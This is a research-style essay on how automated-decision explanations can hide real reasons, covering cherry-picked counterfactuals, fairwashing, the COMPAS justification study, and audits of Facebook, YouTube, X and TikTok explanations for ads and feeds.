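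The participants in both experiments were getting advice from AI and could ignore it, but a refused applicant can't ignore the refusal. Someone who trusts bad advice too much ends up with a wrong answer, whereas an applicant who trusts a bad explanation may give up a justified complaint. Applicants are also already disappointed, which gives them a reason to look for mistakes, and they can check what a letter says about their own income or debts. But they can rarely check a lender's statistics about other borrowers, and a letter full of such statistics would have the expert style that worked best on Fan and colleagues' participants.

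## How can an operator choose a reason that hides the real one?

An operator can usually hide the real reason for an automated decision without inventing a false one, because most such decisions have several true explanations and the operator can give one that leaves out the embarrassing fact. If its model is too complex to read, the operator can also describe it with a simpler model that looks fairer. Researchers have tested how well these methods could work and whether an auditor could detect them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments on public records, so it shows what operators could do but not how often they do it.

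### Why one decision has many valid explanations

Any of several changes would usually have reversed a refusal, and software adds to the variety. Many programs that generate counterfactuals don't check every possible change because that would take too long. Some try changes at random and stop at the first one that works. The operator may get a different answer by running such a program again with a different "seed", the number that starts the random sequence. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out that different methods can explain the same decision differently, and that even one method can produce several explanations.

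Lists of factors vary too, because there is no single correct way to divide a result among factors that acted together. SHAP uses a method from game theory, which *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, her ride costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. Bob has a worse passenger rating, so if he books first, his ride costs $15, and adding Alice costs $5. The total is $20 either way, but each person's contribution depends on the order. Averaging over both orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob a share of $12.50. SHAP averages the contributions of facts about an applicant in the same way. This is a sensible convention, but others would divide the same total differently.

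LIME requires even more choices. It looks for a simple model that copies the real one for people similar to the applicant:

$$\text{explanation} = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the real model and *g* is a simple model from a permitted family *G*. *L* measures how much *g*'s outputs differ from *f*'s for people similar to the applicant *x*, π defines who counts as similar, and Ω penalizes complexity. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, note that mathematics doesn't determine how to measure error, similarity or complexity, or which models belong in the family. Someone has to make these choices, and a different reasonable choice may put a different factor at the top of the list.

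An honest operator also has to make these choices, as does a platform like Facebook when it decides which of a user's characteristics to show as the reason for an advertisement.

### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender that refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But the lender knew that it would also have accepted her the first time if she had been a man. It claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest facts, so by its own standard it should have told her this. Because the advice she got was true and worked, Alice is even less likely to suspect anything.

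The formal definition starts with the set of admissible explanations, meaning everything that the operator's models and explanation methods produce for this person. A utility function then scores each explanation, for example by how few facts it changes. The scores give a ranking, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The operator cherry-picks if it reports any explanation that ranks below first:

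$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}, \qquad \text{reporting } e \text{ is cherry-picking if } \operatorname{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

In this notation, *x* is the applicant, *F* is the set of models, *A* is the set of methods, and each combination of a model and a method gives one explanation.

Hinns and colleagues work through an example. A lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have accepted her with any of these five sets of facts:

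| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Facts changed | Rank by changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

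Ranked by fewest changes, e1 comes first because it changes only income and gender. The lender doesn't want to mention gender, so it would rather report e3, but reporting e3 is cherry-picking by this measure.

The lender can get around this by announcing a different measure. Suppose it says that it prefers the explanation closest to the applicant's real situation. It puts every fact on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the €10,000 between the lowest and highest incomes counts as 1, as do the five years between the lowest and highest ages. A change of gender or job type also counts as 1. The distances of the two explanations are then

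$$e_1: \sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 1.044 \qquad e_3: \sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.025$$

and e3 comes first. Distance is a standard measure, and an auditor would have no obvious reason to object to it. Hinns and colleagues call this trick "omittance". The operator omits the measure it really used and discloses another under which its favourite explanation wins.

Adding an explanation that nobody would choose can even change which one comes first. Suppose the list also included a permanent job with an income of €45,000. The income scale would then cover €20,000 instead of €10,000, so each difference in income would count half as much. The distance would be 1.011 for e1 and 1.021 for e3, and the explanation that mentions gender would come first again.

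The definition works only if the operator fixes its measure and methods before it sees the candidate explanations, as Hinns and colleagues assume. Otherwise, a lender could privately rank explanations by how little they embarrass it, report the top one, and pass the test. A lender could also set its software never to vary gender, so that no explanation in the set would mention gender. The counterfactuals in John-Mathews's experiment completely hid the algorithm's sexism, but they would pass the test because they used only facts that applicants could change.

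### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could catch an operator that cherry-picks explanations. They trained a model on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and generated ten counterfactuals per person with ten random seeds. The operator avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had everything the operator chose to disclose, including the code, the seeds and the stated measure.

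The auditor found that some explanations weren't the best available after checking only ten cases when the operator claimed to rank by distance. The same ten cases showed no discrepancy when the operator claimed to rank by the number of changes, because many explanations tied for first place. The auditor checked 100 cases and found 8 discrepancies. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the problem 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy.

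Cherry-picking is harder to detect if the operator doesn't disclose its seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering 500 people. One run in each pair could change any fact, while the other avoided the sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run produced better explanations, needing fewer changes on average. The program stops at the first change that works, so excluding some facts can lead it to a better explanation by chance. An auditor who looked only for unusually poor explanations would therefore miss many cherry-picked ones.

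A program that searched more thoroughly would leave less random variation for an operator to exploit. But Hinns and colleagues found that switching explanation methods changed the results more than changing the random seed did, so an operator could also try several methods and report the explanation it liked best.

Applicants who pool their letters but know nothing else about the lender's system can prove almost nothing. They would have to find one better explanation that the system could have produced to establish cherry-picking, and rule out every better explanation to clear the lender, which is impossible if the lender might have used any model and any method.

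An exception is when the lender says its model is simple, as many banks' models are. Suppose the lender writes to a woman that she would have got a loan with an income above €50,000, and to a man that he would have got one with an income below €50,000. A points system that adds up scores for income and gender could not produce both results, because extra income would either help everyone or hurt everyone. The two letters together would prove that the lender had misdescribed its system. Most cherry-picked explanations don't contradict each other this clearly.

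Even when an auditor has full access, rerunning the lender's code and getting the same explanation confirms only that the stated procedure can produce it. The lender may have tried fifty other procedures first. This is why Hinns and colleagues trust rules that operators have to follow from the start more than checks on explanations afterwards.

### Good reasons for opposite decisions

An operator can also give a reason unconnected to how its system works, as long as the reason fits the facts. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested this on the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The local authorities had assessed them in 2013 and 2014 with COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether people will reoffend.

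Zhou and Joachims required an acceptable justification to be simple, verifiable and relevant. A simple justification used no more than two facts in one version of the test and three in another. A verifiable one could be checked by anyone against public records. A relevant one fitted the defendant and supported the decision. An example might be "We rated you low-risk because people with no earlier convictions reoffend significantly less often than defendants in general." Acceptable facts included only criminal history and the current charge, not race, sex or age.

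They used 4,937 of the records to find every statement of this kind that held up statistically. Then they tried to use those statements to justify the decisions four systems made about the other 1,235 people. The first system was COMPAS itself. The second was deliberately racist and sorted people by race alone. The third, the "oracle", rated people by whether they actually reoffended, so it was never wrong. The fourth assigned ratings at random.

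| System | Decisions with an acceptable justification | Sufficiency without race | Sufficiency with race allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 92% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Racist | 88% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Oracle | 92% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These figures are for justifications with up to three facts. For 68% of the people, Zhou and Joachims found acceptable justifications for both a high-risk and a low-risk rating. An operator could therefore defend either decision about them, regardless of how it made the decision. The researchers found acceptable justifications for only slightly more of the perfect system's ratings than the racist system's, and even for five out of six random ratings.

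This is partly because Zhou and Joachims tried a huge number of combinations of facts, some of which will appear to predict reoffending by chance. But most people also have some facts that suggest a low risk and others that suggest a high one. A defendant might have no earlier convictions but face a charge that is common among people who reoffend, so a true statement could support either a low or a high rating.

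Defendants who compared their letters would do better. Zhou and Joachims measured how well the justifications held up across cases, partly with a score called sufficiency. For each person, they took the justification that person received and found everyone else it could apply to. They then worked out how many of those people had got the same decision, and averaged the results:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{people who fit reason } i \text{ and got the same decision as person } i}{\text{people who fit reason } i}$$

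If a reason fits 50 people and 31 of them got the same decision, it scores 0.62. A low score means the stated reason often applies to people who got a different decision.

The racist system scored poorly, at 0.62, but so did COMPAS, at 0.67, and the perfect system did no better. Even honest short reasons score poorly, because any short reason fits many different people. Zhou and Joachims could not find a threshold that separated a dishonest operator from one that was keeping its letters simple.

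Allowing race as a reason exposed the racist system. Its sufficiency jumped from 0.62 to 0.92, while the other systems' scores barely moved. However, this system used only race. One that gave race a small weight alongside other facts would presumably show a much smaller jump, which an auditor could easily mistake for the slight increases in the other systems' scores. Zhou and Joachims are therefore cautious about the comparison. They also point out that an auditor could make this comparison without any explanation from the operator, using only the decisions and the facts about the people concerned.

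### Fairwashing

In those tests, the operator wrote a separate reason for each person. An operator can also give everyone the same simplified model and claim that it shows roughly how the real system works. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) defined "fairwashing" as promoting the false impression that a model is fair, and showed how an operator could do this with a simplified model. In their hypothetical example, a group of people complain that a company treated them unfairly and demand to know how it made its decisions.

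The usual test of a simplified model is its fidelity, the share of people for whom it gives the same result as the real one. Aïvodji and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who got the favourable result. They then searched for short lists of rules that had high fidelity but were less unfair than the real model.

On US census data, the real model predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 13 percentage points. The best list of rules agreed with the model 91% of the time but had a gap of only 6 points. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important factor in the real model and the least important in the list of rules. On the Florida records, one list cut the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but it agreed with the model only 75% of the time, so a careful auditor might have rejected it.

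A simplified model with high fidelity can still be used for fairwashing, because fidelity measures how many decisions the model gets wrong but not which people they affect. Suppose a lender receives applications from 500 men and 500 women and accepts 300 of the men and 235 of the women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A simplified model copies every decision except that it accepts 65 of the women whom the lender refused. It therefore accepts 300 people of each sex, which removes the gap. Its fidelity is still 93.5%, because it matches the lender's decision for 935 of the 1,000 applicants. The 65 women it gets wrong could be the people with grounds to complain.

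Aïvodji and colleagues also generated explanations for individuals, including 2,634 women for whom the model had predicted a low income. For every one of these women, they found an explanation that matched the model's prediction and treated men and women equally. This standard was easy to meet, because each explanation had to agree with the model about only one woman. Even a rule that predicted a low income for everybody would have met it. But a real applicant who receives a single explanation can't test it against anyone else's result either.

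Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested doctored explanations on four sets of records with several kinds of model. They produced explanations that were at most half as unfair as the real model, with fidelity above 96% for one set of records and above 81% for the hardest. Fidelity stayed about the same when they applied the explanations to new people or to a different model, as might happen when an operator updates its own. Honest simplified models had nearly the same fidelity as the doctored ones, so an auditor who checked only fidelity would have little chance of telling them apart.

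Some of these successes were easy. The real models' gaps in the records of Taiwanese credit card users were only about one to four percentage points, so halving them hid very little. The results for the Florida records are better evidence because the gaps there were up to 31 points.

Other researchers, whom Hinns and colleagues cite, have shown that operators can also build discriminatory models for which LIME and SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations.

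### Trusting a model that uses race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading explanations would persuade people with some expertise. They recruited 47 law students who knew about bail, the decision whether to release someone before trial. The students said that race and gender were the facts a bail model should most clearly avoid using. They most wanted it to consider whether a defendant had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court.

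Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They made three simplified explanations of it, all with fidelity between 97% and 99%. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail and missed court dates | Would use the model |
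|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 9% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are too large to dismiss. In their written comments, the students mostly based their answers on whether race and gender appeared. A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, didn't stop them from trusting the model.

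Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can mislead even if its fidelity is perfect. Suppose everyone in a town's northern postcode belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in its southern postcode to another. A lender that refuses the first group could say it refuses people from the northern postcode. The two rules give identical results for every applicant, so comparing results could not show which one the lender uses. Real correlations are weaker, but a model can combine several of them.

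In the experiment, a set of rules that never mentioned race gave the same result as the real model for 98% of defendants. If a court had replaced the model with those rules, almost everyone would have received the same rating, yet most students would presumably have found the rules acceptable. People who judge a system only by the facts it uses may therefore approve one that treats a racial group as badly as a system that uses race. The explanations were still misleading, because the students believed something false about the model they were approving.

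In a small follow-up, six other participants could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the other evidence. An operator can hide a fact more easily when it decides which questions people can ask.

### "Insincere by design"

Babic and Cohen argue that a post-hoc explanation has a basic flaw even if nobody manipulates it. The software that produces it builds a second, simpler model that imitates the real one. If the imitation were perfect, the operator could use it to make the decisions and wouldn't need the original. So the explanation describes a different model from the one that made the decision. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they don't mean that the software has intentions.

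Babic and Cohen compare this to a clerk whose judge has just refused someone parole. The prisoner asks why. The clerk doesn't know, but looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school diploma in prison. This prisoner hadn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason. It fits the morning's cases, but the judge may never have considered diplomas. If everyone who got parole had happened to wear a blue T-shirt, the T-shirt would have fitted just as well as a reason. They call such a reason a "moral sedative", because it calms the prisoner without telling them why they were refused. The prisoner could also spend the next year studying for a diploma that makes no difference.

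Their main example is an invented law school that admits students based on an entrance test and their average university grade. A neural network makes the decisions, and LIME explains each one with a simple formula that works for similar applicants. The formula for a typical applicant implies that someone with a test score of 175 needs a grade of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. The school can avoid this error by giving every applicant their own formula, but then the formulas contradict each other. Two rejected applicants who compared their formulas might find that each would have been admitted under the other's.

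The charge of insincerity seems too strong for a school that is open about using an approximation. Babic and Cohen imagine the school saying something like "This formula roughly describes how we treat people like you", which is sincere. The school would be dishonest if it presented the formula as its actual admissions rule. The charge also fits counterfactual explanations less well than it fits LIME. If a lender reruns its real model with a higher income and the model accepts the applicant, then "You would have got the loan with £45,000" is true of the real model. An operator can still mislead people by choosing which of these accurate statements to report.

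Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read directly. The law school in their example could divide the test score by 100, divide the grade by 2, and admit anyone whose total is above 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 175 and a grade of 3.8 gets 1.75 + 1.9 = 3.65 and is admitted. Rejected applicants can work out what they would need next year, and the school can't give two of them conflicting accounts of the rule.

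Readable models can be less accurate. In Babic and Cohen's invented data on 150 students, a simple model made nine mistakes and the neural network six. They therefore tentatively suggest banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedures are at stake, rather than requiring readable ones everywhere. Price (2025), in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, agrees and adds that in much of medicine people might reasonably accept less understanding in return for better performance.

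A readable model only helps people who are allowed to read it. The hypothetical lender used a simple points system, but its clerks still told a customer about a missed payment and left out the postcode rule. With a model this simple, though, the lender can't claim not to know how it made a decision, and an auditor who obtains the rules can check every letter against them.

### Does the reason have to be the real one?

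Some scholars think an operator needn't give the reason that actually led to its decision. Babic and Cohen discuss the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people mainly want to know whether a decision is justified by the rules of their community. On this view, a bank that can't tell why its model refused an applicant may say that the applicant's income was too low, provided this is true and would be a legitimate ground for refusal. Mathilde Cohen had earlier made a related argument about courts, distinguishing the reasons that motivate a judge from those that justify the ruling. A ruling can be legally valid even if the judge's stated reasons justify it but did not motivate it.

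Babic and Cohen reply that people who want to act on a reason need the real one. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud, but tells the follower that the gap between them had grown too wide. Either would be a good reason to slow down. But the follower won't expect the leader to slow down the next time they fly into cloud, and they may collide. Legitimate reasons can also conceal discrimination. A judge might give black defendants longer sentences and say each time that the defendant showed no remorse, but never hold a lack of remorse against white defendants. The pattern would be racist even though the judge gave an acceptable reason for each sentence.

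Zhou and Joachims's results make Hadfield's position harder to defend. If an operator can find a respectable reason for either decision in two-thirds of cases, requiring it to give one hardly limits what it can decide.

The courts' tolerance of judges also rests on the fact that people often don't know their own motives, so the law can't reasonably insist that judges report them. This doesn't apply to every algorithm, because the reasons for a simple model's decision are in its formula. A large neural network is more like a judge in this respect, which is part of Babic and Cohen's case for using simpler models where possible.

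Other authors defend post-hoc explanations for particular uses. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that scientists can learn from them if researchers acknowledge that they are approximations and test them rigorously. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, defend their use by doctors. Scientists and doctors usually want to find out where a model goes wrong, and can check an explanation against other evidence. A refused applicant, by contrast, depends for an explanation on an organisation that may not want its mistakes found. These defences are compatible with the argument by Bordt and colleagues that post-hoc explanations can't serve the law's aims in the applicant's situation, because they are so ambiguous that the operator can always choose a convenient one.

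Babic and Cohen have since moved some way towards justification themselves. In their 2026 paper with Savulescu, they still say that post-hoc explanations fail to give a model's real reasons, but they argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and has ethically justifiable effects, even if nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because trials have shown that it is effective. A fully transparent system for allocating donated organs could still lose people's trust if one of its rules disadvantaged drivers of red sports cars.

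This moves the argument from single decisions to the whole system. Babic and colleagues may be right that a lender should first have to show that its model is accurate and treats groups acceptably. But a system that meets that standard still makes mistakes about individuals, and evidence that it works well on average won't help an applicant discover that the lender has recorded the wrong income.

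## What do social media explanations tell users?

A refused borrower usually can't check a lender's explanation, because the lender holds the records. Explanations on social media are easier to test, because researchers can set up cases where they already know part of the truth. They can buy an advertisement and see how Facebook explains it to the people who receive it, or run a TikTok account and see whether TikTok describes the account's behaviour correctly.

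Facebook introduced a "Why am I seeing this?" button for advertisements in 2014, and other platforms followed. Less is at stake than in a loan decision, but a platform may choose an advertisement based on a guess about someone's health or finances, and a feed can keep showing posts about a subject that distresses the user.

Users can check little of what platforms tell them. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) collected 210 notices and controls about how platforms select posts or advertisements or police content, taken from the apps of six platforms. They judged that 82% helped users understand something. Only 14% gave users anything to check, such as a history or a public record, and 5% offered a way to contest the decision. Guo and Wei didn't examine whether the notices were true.

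### Buying advertisements to test the explanations

For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues wrote a browser extension that recorded the advertisements people saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanations for them. They persuaded 35 people, mainly colleagues and relatives, to install it, and collected 26,173 advertisements.

For most of these ads, only Facebook and the advertiser knew whom the advertiser had asked to reach. The researchers therefore bought 135 ad campaigns of their own for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, aimed them at their volunteers, and compared the explanations with the targeting criteria they had chosen. They bid about three times Facebook's suggested price to make sure they won the auctions for advertising space. Of the campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and 14 volunteers supplied 254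 explanations.

Advertisers on Facebook can combine attributes, such as an interest in photography, to describe their audience. Most of Facebook's explanations of why a user saw an ad had two parts. The first gave one attribute as a reason. The second began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and listed an age range, a gender and a location that the advertiser might have chosen.

Andreou and colleagues defined five properties that an explanation can have, and tested Facebook's explanations for each.

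| Property | Meaning | Result for Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Lists only attributes that the advertiser chose | Failed: suggested locations that nobody had chosen |
| Completeness | Lists every chosen attribute that the user has | Failed: gave one attribute, however many the advertiser used |
| Personalisation | Depends on which of the chosen attributes the user has | Passed |
| Consistency | Is the same for users with the same attributes | No failures found |
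| Determinism | Is the same each time a user gets an advertisement with the same targeting | Mostly passed: 3% of advertisements that a user saw repeatedly came with different explanations |

They also distinguished two failures of correctness. An explanation is "incorrect" if it states as fact that the advertiser used an attribute when it didn't, and "misleading" if it only suggests that the advertiser may have used it.

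An explanation can be useful without having all five properties. A regulator looking for discrimination needs a complete list, which might overwhelm someone who is merely curious. A platform could also always hide the most sensitive attribute and still give consistent, deterministic explanations.

### One reason out of several

In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three attributes at once. Every explanation mentioned only one of them.

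When an ad targeted two attributes of the same kind, such as two interests, Facebook seemed to mention the one that more of its users had, as it did in all 52 explanations. In one test, the researchers targeted people interested in both video games and photography, and Facebook mentioned video games. Suppose a travel company targets the same two interests among people on its customer list and doesn't choose a location. Going by the patterns Andreou and colleagues found, a customer in Saarbrücken would learn the following.

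| What the company chose | What the customer would read |
|---|---|
| Interest in video games (915 million users) | The company wants to reach people interested in video games |
| Interest in photography (659 million users) | Nothing |
| Being on the customer list | Nothing |
| No location | The company may want to reach people who live in or near Saarbrücken |

The stated reason, an interest in video games, is true. The company required both interests, so the customer could leave the audience by removing video games from their profile. But they wouldn't learn that the company had used its own records about them.

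The most common attribute is the least informative. If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another, the rarer one explains much better why an advertisement reached this person and not someone else. Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that almost everybody has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which applied to two billion people.

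Adding the use of mobile devices to hide another attribute might not have worked well, because Facebook also ranked different kinds of attributes. Demographic facts came first, then interests, then the advertiser's own customer data, and finally behaviour, which included mobile use. Adding mobile use would therefore have hidden only another behaviour. To hide an interest, an advertiser would have needed a more common interest or a demographic fact. The ranking is a concern because earlier research had found that people often consider their behaviour more sensitive than their demographics. But only 16 of the campaigns that compared different kinds of attributes included a behaviour, so behaviour's place at the bottom is less certain than the rule about common attributes.

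Facebook also let advertisers exclude people with a given attribute. In three tests, the explanations never mentioned the exclusion. ProPublica journalists had already shown that advertisers could exclude people from housing advertisements by race. The people excluded would never see the advertisement, so they couldn't click for an explanation, and those who did see it wouldn't find out that anyone had been excluded.

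Some attributes came from data brokers, companies such as Acxiom that compile information from shops, surveys and public records. In the United States, brokers supplied 45% of the attributes on Facebook's standard list, including people's net worth and how they used credit cards. When the researchers targeted an ad using one of these attributes, the explanation mentioned data from Acxiom but not what the data was. None of the brokers' attributes appeared on the page where users could see what Facebook had inferred about them.

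The researchers chose no location for 65 campaigns, but the explanations for all of them misleadingly suggested that they wanted to reach people in the user's current location. Andreou and colleagues suspected that Facebook added the location automatically, and didn't believe that it meant to mislead anyone.

The researchers found dozens of incomplete explanations from Facebook, but their sample of fourteen volunteers was too small to show how often this happened.

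### When the advertiser hardly chooses

Advertisers on Facebook no longer need to describe their audience in detail. Facebook's owner, Meta, offers AI tools called Advantage+ that find likely customers based on people's past purchases, browsing and similarity to others. An advertiser might ask only for adults in the United States. An explanation that listed those two criteria would be correct and complete by the 2018 definitions, but users still wouldn't know why the software had picked them.

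In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 Facebook users and picked out those for things available in only one area, such as a local event or a house for sale. For 67% of these local advertisements, the explanation gave only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States. An estate agent has little reason to pay to reach the whole country, so something the explanation left out had probably narrowed the audience.

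Castleman and Korolova think Advantage+ is a likely cause, but Meta doesn't disclose which advertisements use it. The researchers' categories also cover only the advertiser's criteria. Meta had added a section in 2023 about how the user's own activity influenced the choice of advertisement, so some users may have received more information than the 67% suggests. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Burgess, Carah and colleagues, 2024) used Australian data and also found that Meta's explanations don't always match how its system works.

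The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users "meaningful information" about the main criteria behind each advertisement. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit, analysed 48,511 explanations that real users had received on four platforms in Germany. One of the researchers, Oana Goga, had also worked on the 2018 study. They counted an explanation as precise if it gave actual values, such as "aged 18–24", and not just "your age".

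| Platform | Precise | Identified who chose the criteria | Identified the source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 99% | no overall figure | 84% |
| Instagram | nearly 100% | 89% | 72% |
| X | 77% | 89% | about 15% |
| YouTube | 1% | 16% | about 15% |

Facebook's 84% figure covers only the half of its explanations for which the researchers could match a data source to a criterion. X's explanations regularly attributed the choice to the advertiser and never to X's own algorithm.

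Facebook's explanations scored almost perfectly for precision but told users less than that score suggests. Nearly nine-tenths of the reasons in the Facebook sample concerned demographics, time or place. "Aged 18 or over and living in Germany" counts as precise in this audit, but Castleman and Korolova would call the same kind of explanation generic. It gives exact criteria but leaves out what distinguishes this user from millions of others.

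Benzaamia and colleagues also tested the accuracy of YouTube's explanations. They set up four profiles with different privacy settings, ran the same 60 searches on each, and found 11 advertisements that reached all four. For the profile with personalisation and search history switched on, the explanations listed the search terms as a reason. For the others, they listed only the time of day and the general location. The researchers conclude that YouTube used the search terms in every case but disclosed them selectively. This is plausible, since they had just run the same searches on all four profiles. But they hadn't bought the advertisements themselves, so they couldn't rule out that a campaign had several criteria and matched different profiles on different ones.

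Outsiders can also check the explanations without an experiment, by comparing them with the public record that large platforms must publish of the advertisements they run, including the targeting. For Google, which owns YouTube, 46.5% of the criteria that users saw in their explanations were missing from the public record, compared with 28.9% for X. In these cases, at least one of the two accounts must be incomplete, even if outsiders can't tell how the advertiser really targeted people.

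### "You commented on similar videos"

TikTok explains why it shows users particular videos, as well as advertisements. The explanation for a video is in the share menu, under "Why this video?". When the option launched, Social Media Today noted that the reasons for showing a video "may include" the ones listed.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked TikTok's explanations for its recommendations against the user's behaviour, since there was no advertiser whose instructions they could compare with the explanations. They ran automated accounts (sockpuppets), so they knew everything each account had done. One account never commented on anything, yet the explanations for 34% of the videos TikTok recommended to it included "You commented on similar videos".

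The words "may include" can excuse uncertainty about whether a reason mattered, but not a false statement about what the user did. A real user who believed the statement might stop commenting to change their feed, which would do nothing if comments had never been the cause. They might also worry that someone else had used their account.

Other reasons were too general to be much use. Some, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. Even if true, this applies equally to every other user in the country. Mousavi and colleagues found many explanations that didn't fit their accounts' behaviour, and called for more accurate and detailed ones.

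The cause of the false comments is unclear. TikTok might use one standard sentence for several kinds of activity, or treat an account as if it had done what similar accounts did. Either practice would be careless, but could happen without anyone deciding to deceive users.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

Platforms keep changing, so findings about them can become outdated. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits of how TikTok chooses videos (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The work took about nine person-months. Some of the original code was missing or incomplete, TikTok had changed its website, and it banned 20 of their new accounts during or after the tests.

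An earlier audit had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in 2025, more than three years later, watching videos had the strongest effect. The average similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also fallen from 35% to about 10%. Some findings depended on how the researchers measured similarity.

Mosnar and colleagues then asked TikTok for its records on their accounts, as EU data protection law allows. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The accounts had used TikTok's website, and likes and follows that real people made there were often missing as well. This matters for audits because an explanation that leaves out a like isn't necessarily dishonest if TikTok never recorded it.

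The false comments are harder to explain this way, because a missing record can make TikTok overlook something an account did but can't produce comments the account never made. The 34% figure comes from one period, though, and TikTok may have since corrected the problem or made it worse.

### Can users act on the explanation?

Platforms present their explanations partly as a way to control what one sees. That requires a control that works and that people can find.

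Facebook lets users choose to "See less" of a topic and promises that "you won't get as many ads about that topic". Castleman and Korolova asked some participants to use this setting for either parenting or weight control, and compared them with participants who didn't. Many participants had seen no ads on their topic, so the researchers first sent them to the websites of relevant advertisers.

| Average share of advertisements on the topic | Before | About two weeks later |
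|---|---|---|
| Parenting, used "See less" | 16% | 14% |
| Parenting, did not use it | 13% | 19% |
| Weight control, used "See less" | 4% | 11% |
| Weight control, did not use it | 3% | 16% |

Castleman and Korolova call the "See less" control ineffective because neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. But for both topics, people who used the control did better than those who didn't. With at most 22 advertisements per person, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its results are stronger evidence that the control doesn't stop advertisements on an unwanted topic than that it has no effect. After people had used it, most advertisements on the unwanted topic still came with generic explanations, which didn't indicate what else they could change.

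TikTok's "Not interested" button works, at least for sockpuppet accounts. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, which let them compare accounts that had the same past but behaved differently. They first trained an account to get cooking videos, then copied it. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested", which is about the same as for a new account.

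Users may never discover this, because the button appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video. Skipping a video, which is the obvious thing to do, was less effective than the button in 10 of 15 further tests with cooking, fitness and sports betting videos.

Kaplan and colleagues also had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again. The topic returned, which they call a relapse, in 11 of 15 tests where the account had previously skipped the videos and in 5 of 15 where it had marked them "Not interested". A relapse would worry someone trying to avoid gambling, though TikTok was responding partly to what the account had just chosen to watch. Real users are less persistent than sockpuppets and have more than one interest, so these figures may not apply to them.

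### What users think of the explanations

In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to rate explanations in the styles of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclosed how their algorithms worked. Participants' understanding of algorithms affected their ratings more than the platform or explanation style did, and those who understood more gave higher ratings.

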